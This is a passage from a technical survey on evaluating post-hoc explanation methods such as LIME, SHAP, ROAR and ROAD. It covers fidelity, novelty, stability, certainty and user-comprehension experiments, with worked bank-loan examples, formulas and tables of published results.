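ROAR tests explanations on a retrained network, not the one they were meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is therefore more a measure of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a bank records income twice, in two columns, and its classifier uses only the first. A correct explanation names the first column. When ROAR removes it, the new classifier learns to use the second, accuracy stays the same, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate information is a problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies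 are gone. That would reveal the duplication, but not which copy the original classifier used.

Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of each bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped blank, and the new network can recognise the bird from its outline. Deleting the pixels marked by a good explanation might then lower the network's accuracy only slightly.

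Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to get a good score without a good explanation. They blurred finished heat maps, or spread out their highest values, without using the image or the classifier. Such processing can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons across three datasets. There was an earlier sign of this in the 2021 CIFAR-10 study, where smoothing one method's heat maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the best methods.

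The likely reason is that deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid blocks, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. Song and colleagues checked this on photographs of birds with two random rankings, neither of which used the classifier. With half the image removed, the retrained network had 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had used scattered pixels as their random control, so a method could beat that control partly because its heat maps are clumpier.

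Song and colleagues also give a proof with two features, in which the class always equals the first and the second is noise. Suppose a correct explanation identifies the first feature for some classifiers and the second for others. Removing the identified feature then destroys the useful information only some of the time. If a rule always selects the first feature, removing that feature destroys the information every time, so the rule gets a better ROAR score even though it gives no information about which classifier is in use. ROAR is a reasonable test of whether an explanation finds informative features in the data, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a particular classifier did.

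### More natural replacements and training with gaps

Another remedy is to make the altered image look more normal. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. This makes the outline of the missing area harder to see, so its shape is less of a clue. ROAD is also meant to make retraining unnecessary, which saves most of the computation. But Song and colleagues found that processed heat maps did better on ROAD too, in 154 of 162 comparisons, so a more natural filling did not remove the advantage of large, smooth patches.

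Generative models can produce much more convincing fillings, but Picard and colleagues explain that they can also restore the evidence that the test is meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generative model paints in new snow because the rest of the picture suggests it. The network's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation fails the test. They also give an example in which the pixels selected by one method looked random and those selected by another formed a pattern. The generative model rebuilt nearly the same image from both, so both methods would get the same deletion score. A low score could result from either the filling or the explanation.

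The filling should therefore be realistic enough that the image still resembles the classifier's training images, but it should not restore the information the test removed. If the answers on the bank's past forms always matched, conditional SHAP has the same weakness, because its realistic replacements never create a mismatch.

Developers can also train the classifier itself on images with random gaps. Images with gaps are then no longer unusual inputs, and one trained classifier can serve for every explanation method and every share of removed pixels. This takes much less computation than ROAR, and the test uses the same classifier that people will use. Vision transformers suit this approach because they take in an image as separate patches, so developers can leave some out instead of painting over them. According to Picard and colleagues, earlier work showed that removal is somewhat better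 defined for these networks.

This method requires training the classifier on images with gaps from the start, which a bank that buys a finished classifier can't do. A classifier trained with gaps may also rely on different features from one trained without them, so explanations of the first may not apply to the second. A classifier trained only on images with small, scattered gaps may still react oddly when half the image is missing.

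These remedies are not designed for a developer who wants to mislead the evaluator. Such a developer can build a classifier that behaves differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones. Explanations and fidelity tests that rely on perturbed inputs would then agree with each other but be wrong about how the classifier treats real inputs.

### Novelty: when the instance itself is unfamiliar

An instance can be off-distribution before anyone perturbs it, and an explanation with the property of novelty warns the user when this is the case. If the bank has no past applicants over 80, the classifier's output for an 82-year-old is a guess based on younger applicants, and every attribution calculated from that output depends on the same guess. An explanation can still have perfect fidelity if it correctly describes how the classifier made the guess.

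A simple score is the distance to the most similar training case:

novelty(x) = min over training cases x_i of ‖ h(x) − h(x_i) ‖

Here h turns a case into a list of numbers. For a loan applicant, these could be their features, rescaled so that a difference of one euro does not count as much as a difference of one year. For an image, raw pixels are a poor choice because moving a bird slightly to the left changes thousands of them. Picard and colleagues used the network's internal representation to measure how unusual their altered images were for it.

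A loan officer can understand a distance more easily when it is compared with past cases. Suppose 99% of past applicants were within 0.6 of their nearest neighbour, and the new applicant is 2.4 from theirs. The explanation could then begin with "This applicant differs more from the most similar past applicant than 99% of past applicants did from theirs". A density score can also show how unusual an applicant is, by estimating how common similar cases are in the training data. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, it can flag an applicant who resembles one very unusual past case.

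Both scores involve choices that can hide a novel case. With 50 features, an unusual age may go unnoticed among 49 ordinary values. In a network's internal representation, an unfamiliar object can be close to a familiar one because the network has learned to discard the differences. Developers could test the warning by leaving a known group, such as applicants over 70, out of training and checking whether the score later flags them, though a score that flags one group may still miss another.

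EXPLAIN, IME, SHAP and LIME give no such warning, because their attributions describe changes in the output and don't include the distance from the training data. The Shapley values for an 82-year-old add up correctly, as they do for a typical applicant. KernelSHAP has a sample of past cases but uses it only for replacement values. The ResNet50 confidently classified images with no real content, so the classifier's confidence can't serve as a warning either.

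The same distance score could be computed for the copies that a perturbation method makes. Even when an applicant is typical, most of the copies may combine values that never occur together. Reporting both scores would help a user distinguish an unusual applicant from an explanation based on unusual copies.

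## Repeated runs of LIME and SHAP

To test stability, an evaluator produces two explanations that ought to be alike and measures how far apart they are. No correct explanation is needed. But researchers use the word for three different comparisons. Suppose LIME has explained why a random forest rejected Ana's loan application. The evaluator can then

- run LIME on Ana again with another random seed, the number that determines which altered copies LIME draws
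- explain an applicant who is almost identical to Ana
- explain Ana again after recording her differently, for example by age group instead of age in years

When only the seed changes, any difference between LIME's explanations must come from its sampling. A difference between Ana's explanation and a similar applicant's may arise because the forest really treats the two people differently, and a difference after a change of encoding may arise because the forest is receiving different information about Ana.

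### The same instance with another seed

LIME draws new altered copies of the input on every run, and KernelSHAP draws new groups of features to reveal, so their explanations can differ between runs. EXPLAIN and TreeSHAP have no random steps, so they repeat exactly. Fixing the seed makes LIME repeat exactly too, but the explanation still depends on which copies that seed produces.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares which features LIME selects. If each explanation uses p features,

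VSI = average over all pairs of runs of (number of features in both explanations) / p

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of the attributions between runs by checking whether the confidence intervals for the same feature overlap. Wide intervals overlap easily, so a high CSI can mean that LIME drew too few copies to distinguish the attributions.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, used a measure of overlap that corrects for chance. For the top k of d features,

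stability = 1 − (average variance of a feature's presence in the top k) / ( (k/d)(1 − k/d) )

A third option is the average rank correlation between pairs of runs. To see how much the choice matters, suppose three runs of LIME give these reasons for Ana's rejection:

| | Income | Debts | Job | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Run 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Run 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

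| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with the same top feature | 33% |
| VSI, top two features | 100% |
| VSI, top three features | 78% |
| Chance-corrected overlap, top three features | 0.11 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.73 |

The VSI of 78% is only slightly above the 75% that two random selections of three features out of four share on average, so the chance-corrected score is 0.11. The 33% matters to Ana if the bank tells her only the main reason, but if it tells her the top two in no particular order, LIME is perfectly stable.

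*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) adds a metric for the consistency of signs. For each feature, it divides the absolute difference between the number of positive and negative attributions by the number of runs. The average over features is 1 here because every attribution is positive. The same metric can be applied across similar applicants. Signs matter there because, in the paper's example, it makes little sense to advise one person to raise their salary to get a loan and a near-identical person to lower theirs.

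Velmurugan and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP ten times per instance on XGBoost classifiers, which are tree ensembles, using records of three business processes. They compared the top ten features across runs. SHAP scored a perfect 1.00 on all three processes. LIME scored between 0.20 and 0.50 on hospital records and between 0.24 and 0.81 on loan applications, depending on how the researchers had turned each application's history into features. They don't name the SHAP variant, but its perfect score on tree ensembles and running time of under a second suggest TreeSHAP. If so, the result shows the advantage of an exact algorithm and is not evidence about KernelSHAP.

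They also measured the stability of the weights. They divided the variance of each feature's weight by its mean, averaged these ratios across features, and subtracted the result from 1. This score changes with the units. A weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 0.996, but the same weight in percentage points, 10 with a standard deviation of 2, scores 0.60. LIME and SHAP often use different units, so this metric can't fairly compare them.

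LIME was less stable when there were more features. Visani and colleagues describe a related problem. With many features, all the altered copies are about equally far from the instance, so LIME can no longer give more weight to the close ones. On a credit-scoring model with 100 features, LIME gave almost all the features similarly low attributions.

### Nearby instances

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the most common metric for similar instances, the local Lipschitz ratio. Write φ(x) for the list of attributions for instance x. Then

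local Lipschitz ratio = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

It is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the instance, so lower is better. Max-sensitivity leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Bhatt and colleagues that considers only neighbours with the same predicted class. Dhurandhar and colleagues average the differences between an instance and its nearest neighbours in the dataset. The advantages are that the neighbours are real cases and the result doesn't depend on a single extreme one.

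With LIME, the local Lipschitz ratio also includes noise from the random seed. Suppose two runs on the same applicant typically differ by 0.02. That noise alone produces a ratio of 0.04 for a neighbour at a distance of 0.5, and a ratio of 20 for one at a distance of 0.001. LIME therefore appears less stable the more alike the two applicants are, unless the evaluator uses the same seed for both or averages many runs.

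*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that estimate the uncertainty in their attributions and use it to choose which altered copies of the instance to run. The new versions were 53% more stable on average by the local Lipschitz ratio, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on a German credit dataset. Given the same copies, BayesLIME produces the same attributions as LIME, so the gain probably came from less sampling noise. If so, some of the apparent sensitivity to the instance was due to the random seed.

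The rest of the variation in explanations depends largely on the classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used LIME and SHAP to explain two classifiers on the same two-dimensional data. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably within small neighbourhoods for a small neural network.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) bounds how much exact SHAP values can change between nearby instances. Suppose the classifier's output changes by at most L times the distance between two such instances. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, so it can change by at most twice as much, or 2L times the distance. With d features and Euclidean distance, the full list of attributions can change by at most 2√d·L times the distance. SHAP values are therefore stable when the classifier is smooth,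 but they can also be stable when it is steep, because the actual change may be far below the bound.

For a LIME variant, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound of G/(2σ), where G is the classifier's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the perturbations. Halving the spread makes the explanation more local but doubles the bound.

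### Why high stability is not always good

The bank's signed form with "no" on both pages shows how these metrics score a correct explanation. Exact Shapley values involve no sampling, so any change in them comes from the classifier. Each edit to the form below alters one feature, so the edited form is at a distance of 1 from the original.

| Form | Output | Shapley values (A1, A2, A3, A4) | Ratio |
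|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1/3, 5/24, 5/24, 0 | |
| Ink colour changed | 1 | 1/3, 5/24, 5/24, 0 | 0 |
| First answer changed | 0 | 1/6, −5/24, −5/24, 0 | 0.61 |
| Signature removed | 0 | −1/3, 1/24, 1/24, 0 | 0.71 |

The local Lipschitz ratio for the original form is 0.71, well below the bound of 4 from the previous section. A program that returned the same four numbers for every form would score 0, the best possible score. The Shapley values score worse because they change when the form goes from passing to failing, as they should. Restricting the comparison to neighbours with the same prediction helps in this case, because only the change in ink colour is left and the sensitivity is 0.

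Stability can also conflict with a good local description. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the most stable LIME settings that still fit the classifier well near the instance. Searching for stability alone would favour a very wide neighbourhood. On the bank's form, giving distant copies the same weight as close ones makes the attributions steadier from run to run but gives both answers an attribution of 0.

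Researchers who measured both stability and correctness have often found that one did not predict the other. In experiments on readable classifiers, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME was the least stable of three methods but the closest to the known answer by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Velmurugan and colleagues found no pattern between stability and fidelity. LIME was very unstable on the hospital records, yet its fidelity there was similar to that on the other data. They tested fidelity on the features that came up most often in ten runs, which probably cancelled out much of the noise. A bank could do the same if ten runs per applicant are practical.

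### The same instance encoded differently

A person's age can be recorded in years or in groups before it is given to a classifier. The 2008 experiments with EXPLAIN showed that attributions can depend on the number of intervals. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether such a choice changes KernelSHAP and LIME explanations more than a new seed does.

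Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict whether people in a 1994 US census extract earned over $50,000, and did not change the forest afterwards. A wrapper then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their age group, using 3, 5 or 10 groups of either equal width or equal numbers of people. In every condition, Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people, running KernelSHAP with three seeds and LIME with five.

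The important control was the seed-noise floor, the amount the attribution of age changes between seeds when the encoding stays the same. The table shows the median change after grouping, divided by this floor. A value above 1 means grouping changed the attribution more than rerunning the method did.

| Age groups | KernelSHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
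| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's attributions changed by more than the noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two. Without the noise floor, Patel would have reported an effect for LIME in every condition, although a user comparing two single runs could not have told most of these effects from noise. Grouping may still have had an effect where LIME's ratios were small, because Patel compared the two encodings under the same seed, which removes most of the noise, while the floor was measured across different seeds.

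The ratio of 59 is high because KernelSHAP's floor was only 0.00036. The median change behind that ratio was about 0.02, or two percentage points of probability, and with ten groups it was about a tenth of a percentage point. Drawing four times as many samples would halve the floor and double the ratio without noticeably changing the explanation. A ratio above 1 shows that an effect is detectable, but the effect's importance depends on its size in probability.

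It is also debatable whether KernelSHAP's changes count as instability. With three groups of equal width, the forest treats everyone under 41 as 29. Patel proved that explaining the forest behind the wrapper gives exactly the same KernelSHAP values as explaining the original forest with rounded ages for both the person and the past cases that supply replacement values. The forest was working with different information, so a faithful explanation might have to change. LIME, by contrast, still draws its copies with exact ages and fits a straight line through a function that now changes in steps. That may smooth out the effect of the rounding, in which case LIME's apparent steadiness is unreliable.

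The usual checks of the system would have missed the changes. The forest's ability to rank people by income fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, where 1 is perfect. Yet depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while KernelSHAP's attribution of age changed by an unusually large amount compared with seed noise. The order of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979. Readers can therefore ignore the encoding if they only want a shortlist of reasons, but not if they want to know how much age mattered. These figures come from one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the number of groups at which LIME's effect disappears will probably differ elsewhere.

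By default, LIME's software encodes numeric features by quartile before fitting the surrogate. Patel switched this off because it would have grouped ages even in the condition that was supposed to use exact ages.

#### Dividing a document into regions

For images, the encoding is the way LIME divides the picture into regions to hide. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied this division in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using a ResNet50 that sorts scanned documents into types. They explained its classifications of invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. Two of the divisions, Quickshift and SLIC, group similar neighbouring pixels and are standard for photographs. The others use boxes around the text, regular grids or both. The table shows the average rank correlation between repeated runs, the surrogate's fit to the network (R²), and the insertion and deletion scores.

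| Regions | Correlation between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

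Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document. The results for text boxes support this, but the most stable division was the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores what is on the page. The grid was more stable because it has only 16 regions. Stability fell as the number of regions grew, because LIME was ranking more regions, each with a smaller effect, from the same number of altered images. Using more altered images improved stability for every division.

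The row with the rest of the page as one region shows the risk of choosing by stability. Its runs agreed well and its surrogate had the best fit, but it had the worst deletion score and nearly the worst insertion score. The insertion and deletion scores aren't strictly comparable between rows, because the regions differ in number and size, and hiding the rest of the page covers a large area in one step.

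The choice of regions also determined what LIME could reveal. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier work had shown that networks exploit these codes. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the surrounding background. Someone who used SLIC could run LIME many times, get similar explanations and still not notice that the network relied on the code.

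### Separating the method's instability from the classifier's

Kiourti and colleagues argue that the usual metrics penalize explanation methods for the weaknesses of classifiers. When they added slight random noise to an image, a network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and with a little more noise it misclassified 85%. The network classified the images differently even though they looked alike to a person, so there was no reason for their explanations to match.

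Their alternative is Output Similarity-based Robustness, or OSR. It compares explanations only between images that are close together and get nearly the same score for the predicted class:

OSR(x) = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ

F is the logit, the network's raw score for the class before it becomes a probability. To find such images, they train a separate generative network for each image they test.

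They tried OSR on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, training one good and one poor network for each. On the digits, the good network was 99% accurate and the poor one 69%. The older sensitivity metric ranked the explanation methods differently for the good and the poor network, while OSR ranked them in the same order for both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the method rather than the network.

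The evidence is weaker than it looks because halving all of a method's attributions halves its OSR, which gives methods with small attributions an advantage on every network. Ranking methods by the typical size of their attributions could therefore also produce the same order for good and poor networks. A method that always returned the same heat map would have an OSR of 0 and always rank first.

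OSR also can't remove the classifier's influence completely, because a classifier can give two instances the same output for different reasons. For example, an unsigned bank form with matching answers fails, and its Shapley values are −1/3, 1/24, 1/24 and 0. If one answer changes, the form still fails, but it has two faults and its values are −1/6, −1/24, −1/24 and 0. The explanations are 0.20 apart, and OSR would count this difference against the method even though the output is identical and the method has made no error.

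The generated images are also a problem, because the experiments allowed the logit to differ by up to 5. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a fall of 5 lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.87, so the output can change considerably. As printed, the training formula also pushes the generated images towards a fall of at least δ, although the definition requires a fall of at most δ.

OSR corrects one unfairness by not requiring explanations to match when the outputs are far apart. But Kiourti and colleagues did not test it on LIME or SHAP, and it doesn't separate instability caused by the classifier from instability caused by sampling. Repeated runs with different seeds isolate sampling noise better, because the classifier, the instance and the encoding all stay fixed. Where an exact algorithm such as TreeSHAP exists, an evaluator can also compare sampled values with exact ones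 for both neighbours. Any change in the exact values is due to the classifier, and any further change in the sampled values is due to sampling. No such exact reference is available for LIME's choice of neighbourhood or for large networks.

### Certainty about the prediction

Certainty, in the 2018 list, covers both the classifier's confidence and the explanation's own. The usual attributions convey neither.

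Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, therefore treated the explanation and the reliability of a prediction as two separate estimates that users should see together. Their group, which included several of the people behind EXPLAIN and IME, described ways to estimate reliability for any kind of classifier:

- **Bagging variance:** train 50 classifiers on resampled data and measure how much their predictions for this instance vary.
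- **Local cross-validation:** find similar past cases, leave out each one in turn, train on the others and measure the error on the case left out.
- **Neighbours' outcomes:** subtract the prediction from the average true outcome of the most similar past cases.
- **Density:** calculate a density score, as for novelty.

Suppose the bank's classifier gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of repaying, but only three of the five most similar past applicants repaid. The difference is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, so the prediction may be too optimistic, though five cases are weak evidence. The group applied such estimates to predictions of breast cancer recurrence up to 20 years ahead, using data on 1,023 patients. A doctor has good reason to ask how far to trust any one of these predictions.

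All these estimates need past cases, and some need retraining, so a bank with a finished classifier from a supplier may not be able to calculate them. The classifier's own probability can substitute for them only if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of the applicants who get 0.80 repay. If only 65% of them repay and the average applicant's probability is 0.70, the attributions explain why this applicant is more likely than average to repay, when the applicant is slightly less likely. Calibrated explanations correct the probability first and then explain the corrected figure.

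### Certainty about the attributions

The other kind of certainty concerns the numbers in the explanation. BayesLIME gives each attribution a 95% credible interval, a range that should have a 95% probability of containing the coefficient LIME would find with unlimited copies. Slack and colleagues calculated intervals from 100 copies and checked whether they contained the attributions from 10,000 copies. Across two tabular datasets and eleven image classes, BayesLIME's intervals did so in 91% to 97% of cases, and BayesSHAP's in 88% to 98%.

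Their formula for the uncertainty also shows how many copies an explanation needs. If LIME draws N copies in which each feature keeps its value half of the time, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by about

W = 1.96 · √( 4s² / (π̄N) )

Here s² is the average squared gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, and π̄ is the copies' average weight. (Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their formula it is half the width.)

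For the bank's signed form with matching answers, LIME without local weighting gives the signature a coefficient of 0.5 and each answer a coefficient of 0. Its surrogate predicts 1/2 for every signed copy, while the classifier returns 0 or 1, so the squared gap is 1/4. For unsigned copies, both return 0. All copies have weight 1 and half are signed, so s² = 1/8.

| Copies | Signature | Each answer |
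|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0 ± 0.07 |
| 1,600 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0 ± 0.02 |

These intervals are for a typical run, and their centres would vary slightly from run to run. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many copies. Someone who has run 100 copies and wants a margin of 0.05 needs about 670 more, but 100 are enough to tell whether the signature matters more than the answers.

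Slack and colleagues found that explaining images of the digit 4 with the same certainty took from about 200 to 5,000 further copies at their loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. LIME usually uses the same number of copies for every instance, so some explanations are much less certain than others, and the output does not show which.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) estimates the uncertainty of KernelSHAP's attributions from the samples it already draws. The method calculates several independent sets of attributions from small batches and measures how much they vary. In the paper's experiments, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the variance of the full estimate is about m/n times that of a batch, where m is the batch size and n is the total number of samples. The paper suggests stopping when the largest standard deviation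 falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions.

Suppose that after 1,000 samples the attributions for an applicant range from −0.10 to 0.30 and the largest standard deviation is 0.02. The target is 1% of the 0.40 range, or 0.004. That is a fifth of the current value, so the program needs 25 times as many samples, or 25,000. Covert and Lee also found that fewer samples are needed if, each time the program draws a group of features to reveal, it also uses the group of all the other features. On four datasets, this made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average for the same error.

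A narrow interval shows that more sampling would hardly change the attribution, but not that the attribution describes the classifier well. With 5,000 copies, unweighted LIME gives each answer on the bank's form an attribution of 0 ± 0.02. If each changed feature instead halves a copy's weight, the same number of copies gives about 0.22 ± 0.03. Both intervals are narrow and correct for their settings, but they don't overlap.

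Drawing more copies doesn't reduce the surrogate's misfit either. In the unweighted example, the surrogate's typical error stays at √(1/8), or about 0.35. BayesLIME estimates this error separately, and users should see it next to the intervals. In Patel's experiment, LIME's surrogate had a median R² of only about 0.55 with 5,000 copies per explanation, which suggests that the problem is common in practice.

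Using more perturbations also does not reduce the uncertainty that Kononenko and colleagues measured. An applicant's attributions can be exact to three decimal places even if the prediction they explain would have been quite different with a classifier the bank had trained on another sample of past applicants.

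## User experiments on comprehensibility

People can misread an explanation even if it describes the classifier correctly and stays the same from run to run. Comprehensibility is the only property on the 2018 list that researchers can't establish without people. Researchers measure it in three ways, which match the three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

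| Level | Participants | Task | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal stand-in for understanding | Number of features, length of a rule, concentration of the attributions |
| Human-grounded | Anyone suitable | A simplified task | How well people predict the classifier's output |
| Application-grounded | Experts | Their real work | Accuracy, speed and cost of their decisions |

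Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluating a method without people when experiments have already validated that kind of explanation, when the method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. Most papers that report a count of features rely on the first justification, which holds only if someone has run those experiments.

### Counting the parts of an explanation

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 participants were slower and less satisfied when explanations were larger or contained more separate ideas.

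Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019) turned size into a score in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*:

E = w₁/N_i + w₂/N_o + w₃(1 − I)

N_i is the number of pieces of information that go into the classifier, N_o is the number in the explanation, and I is the strength of the interactions between features, from 0 to 1. Each weight is 1/3 by default. A higher score is better. For a system that predicts mortgage bankruptcies, the 30 original features scored 0.17. Condensing them into five traditional lending criteria, such as capital and collateral, raised the score to 0.27. Islam and colleagues did not test the formula on people, so nobody knows whether the increase corresponds to better understanding.

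The formula also lowers the score by 0.17 when an explanation grows from one item to two, but by only 0.02 when it grows from 10 items to 30. Yet Islam and colleagues start from the idea that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once, which suggests that the second change should lower the score more.

Another common score measures how concentrated the attributions are. It divides the sum of their absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so an explanation that attributes everything to one feature scores 1, the best possible result. For the bank's signed form with matching answers, LIME without local weighting scores 1, Shapley values score 1.69 and EXPLAIN scores 1.73. LIME scores best because it attributes nothing to the two answers, although changing either one would make the form fail.

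The best evidence on measuring comprehensibility by counting parts comes from decision trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) had 69 people answer 98 questions about trees with different numbers of leaves and branches. They recorded how long people took, whether they answered correctly and how hard they found the questions. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question mattered most, though earlier researchers had usually overlooked it.

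Suppose two trees for loan applications have eight leaves each. In one, every applicant passes three branching points. In the other, half of the remaining applicants reach a leaf at each branching point, so the average applicant passes about two, but a few pass seven. The second tree is easier to follow for most applicants and much harder for a few. Because leaf count misses this difference, Piltaver and colleagues proposed measures that use weighted leaf depths, and their survey supports these. Counting the features in an attribution probably has the same problem, because a list of ten features is easy to use for someone who needs only the top one.

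### Predicting the classifier's output

If people understand an explanation, they should be able to predict what the classifier will do. In forward simulation, they predict the classifier's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, the classifier's output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of the case.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko published a user experiment in 2014 with 122 computer science students. Each student studied seven examples with a model's predictions, then predicted its output for four new cases. They had eight minutes per set and could use only pencil and paper. One set was about how often crickets chirp, given their length, the humidity and the temperature, but only temperature mattered. The other was about the percentage of insects killed, which depended on the type and amount of insecticide but not on temperature.

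Every student worked first without explanations and then with attributions for the examples. In one version of the experiment, 56 students did the same set twice, so practice could account for any improvement. In the other, 66 students switched to a different set. The table shows the average rank of their errors, with lower ranks for smaller errors. Ranks are comparable only within a row and set.

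| Version and students | Crickets: without → with | Insecticide: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Same set, first-year | 36.00 → 20.00 | 29.50 → 26.50 |
| Different sets, first-year | 30.75 → 21.25 | 28.25 → 23.75 |
| Different sets, fourth-year | 7.75 → 6.62 | 8.30 → 5.70 |

All six improvements were statistically significant. The version with different sets is better evidence, but all students still saw the explanations second, so they may have improved through practice at this kind of task.

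In the cricket set, the attribution for temperature was always the prediction minus 112, and the attributions for length and humidity were always 0. Since the students already had the predictions, all they learned from the attributions was that length and humidity didn't matter. A note saying "only temperature matters" might have worked as well. The experiment is good evidence that attributions help people find the relevant features of a simple model, but a bank's classifier with 50 features will rarely produce such a clear pattern of zeros.

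#### Comparing methods

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared five kinds of explanation using forward and counterfactual tests. They collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted how a neural network would classify film reviews as positive or negative, while others predicted whether another network would classify a person as earning over $50,000.

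The students made predictions before and after they saw explanations, so the baseline was the same examples without explanations. In the forward test, the students saw explanations only for cases they weren't tested on, because LIME's display includes the predicted output, which would have given away the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the network's right and wrong predictions so that students couldn't do well just by guessing the true class.

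Besides LIME and Anchors, they tested "prototype" explanations, which show a similar known case, and "decision boundary" explanations, which show edits that would change the prediction. They also tested a composite of all four. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and their average rating of the explanations out of 7.

| Explanation | Income: change | Income: rating | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating |
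|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.4 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 5.0 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.2 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.9 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.1 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.5 |

Only LIME on the income data clearly improved accuracy, which started at about 71%. This result is tentative because, even if no method worked, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten comparisons would look significant, and LIME's p-value of 0.014 would not pass the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals are also too wide to say that LIME is better than Anchors.

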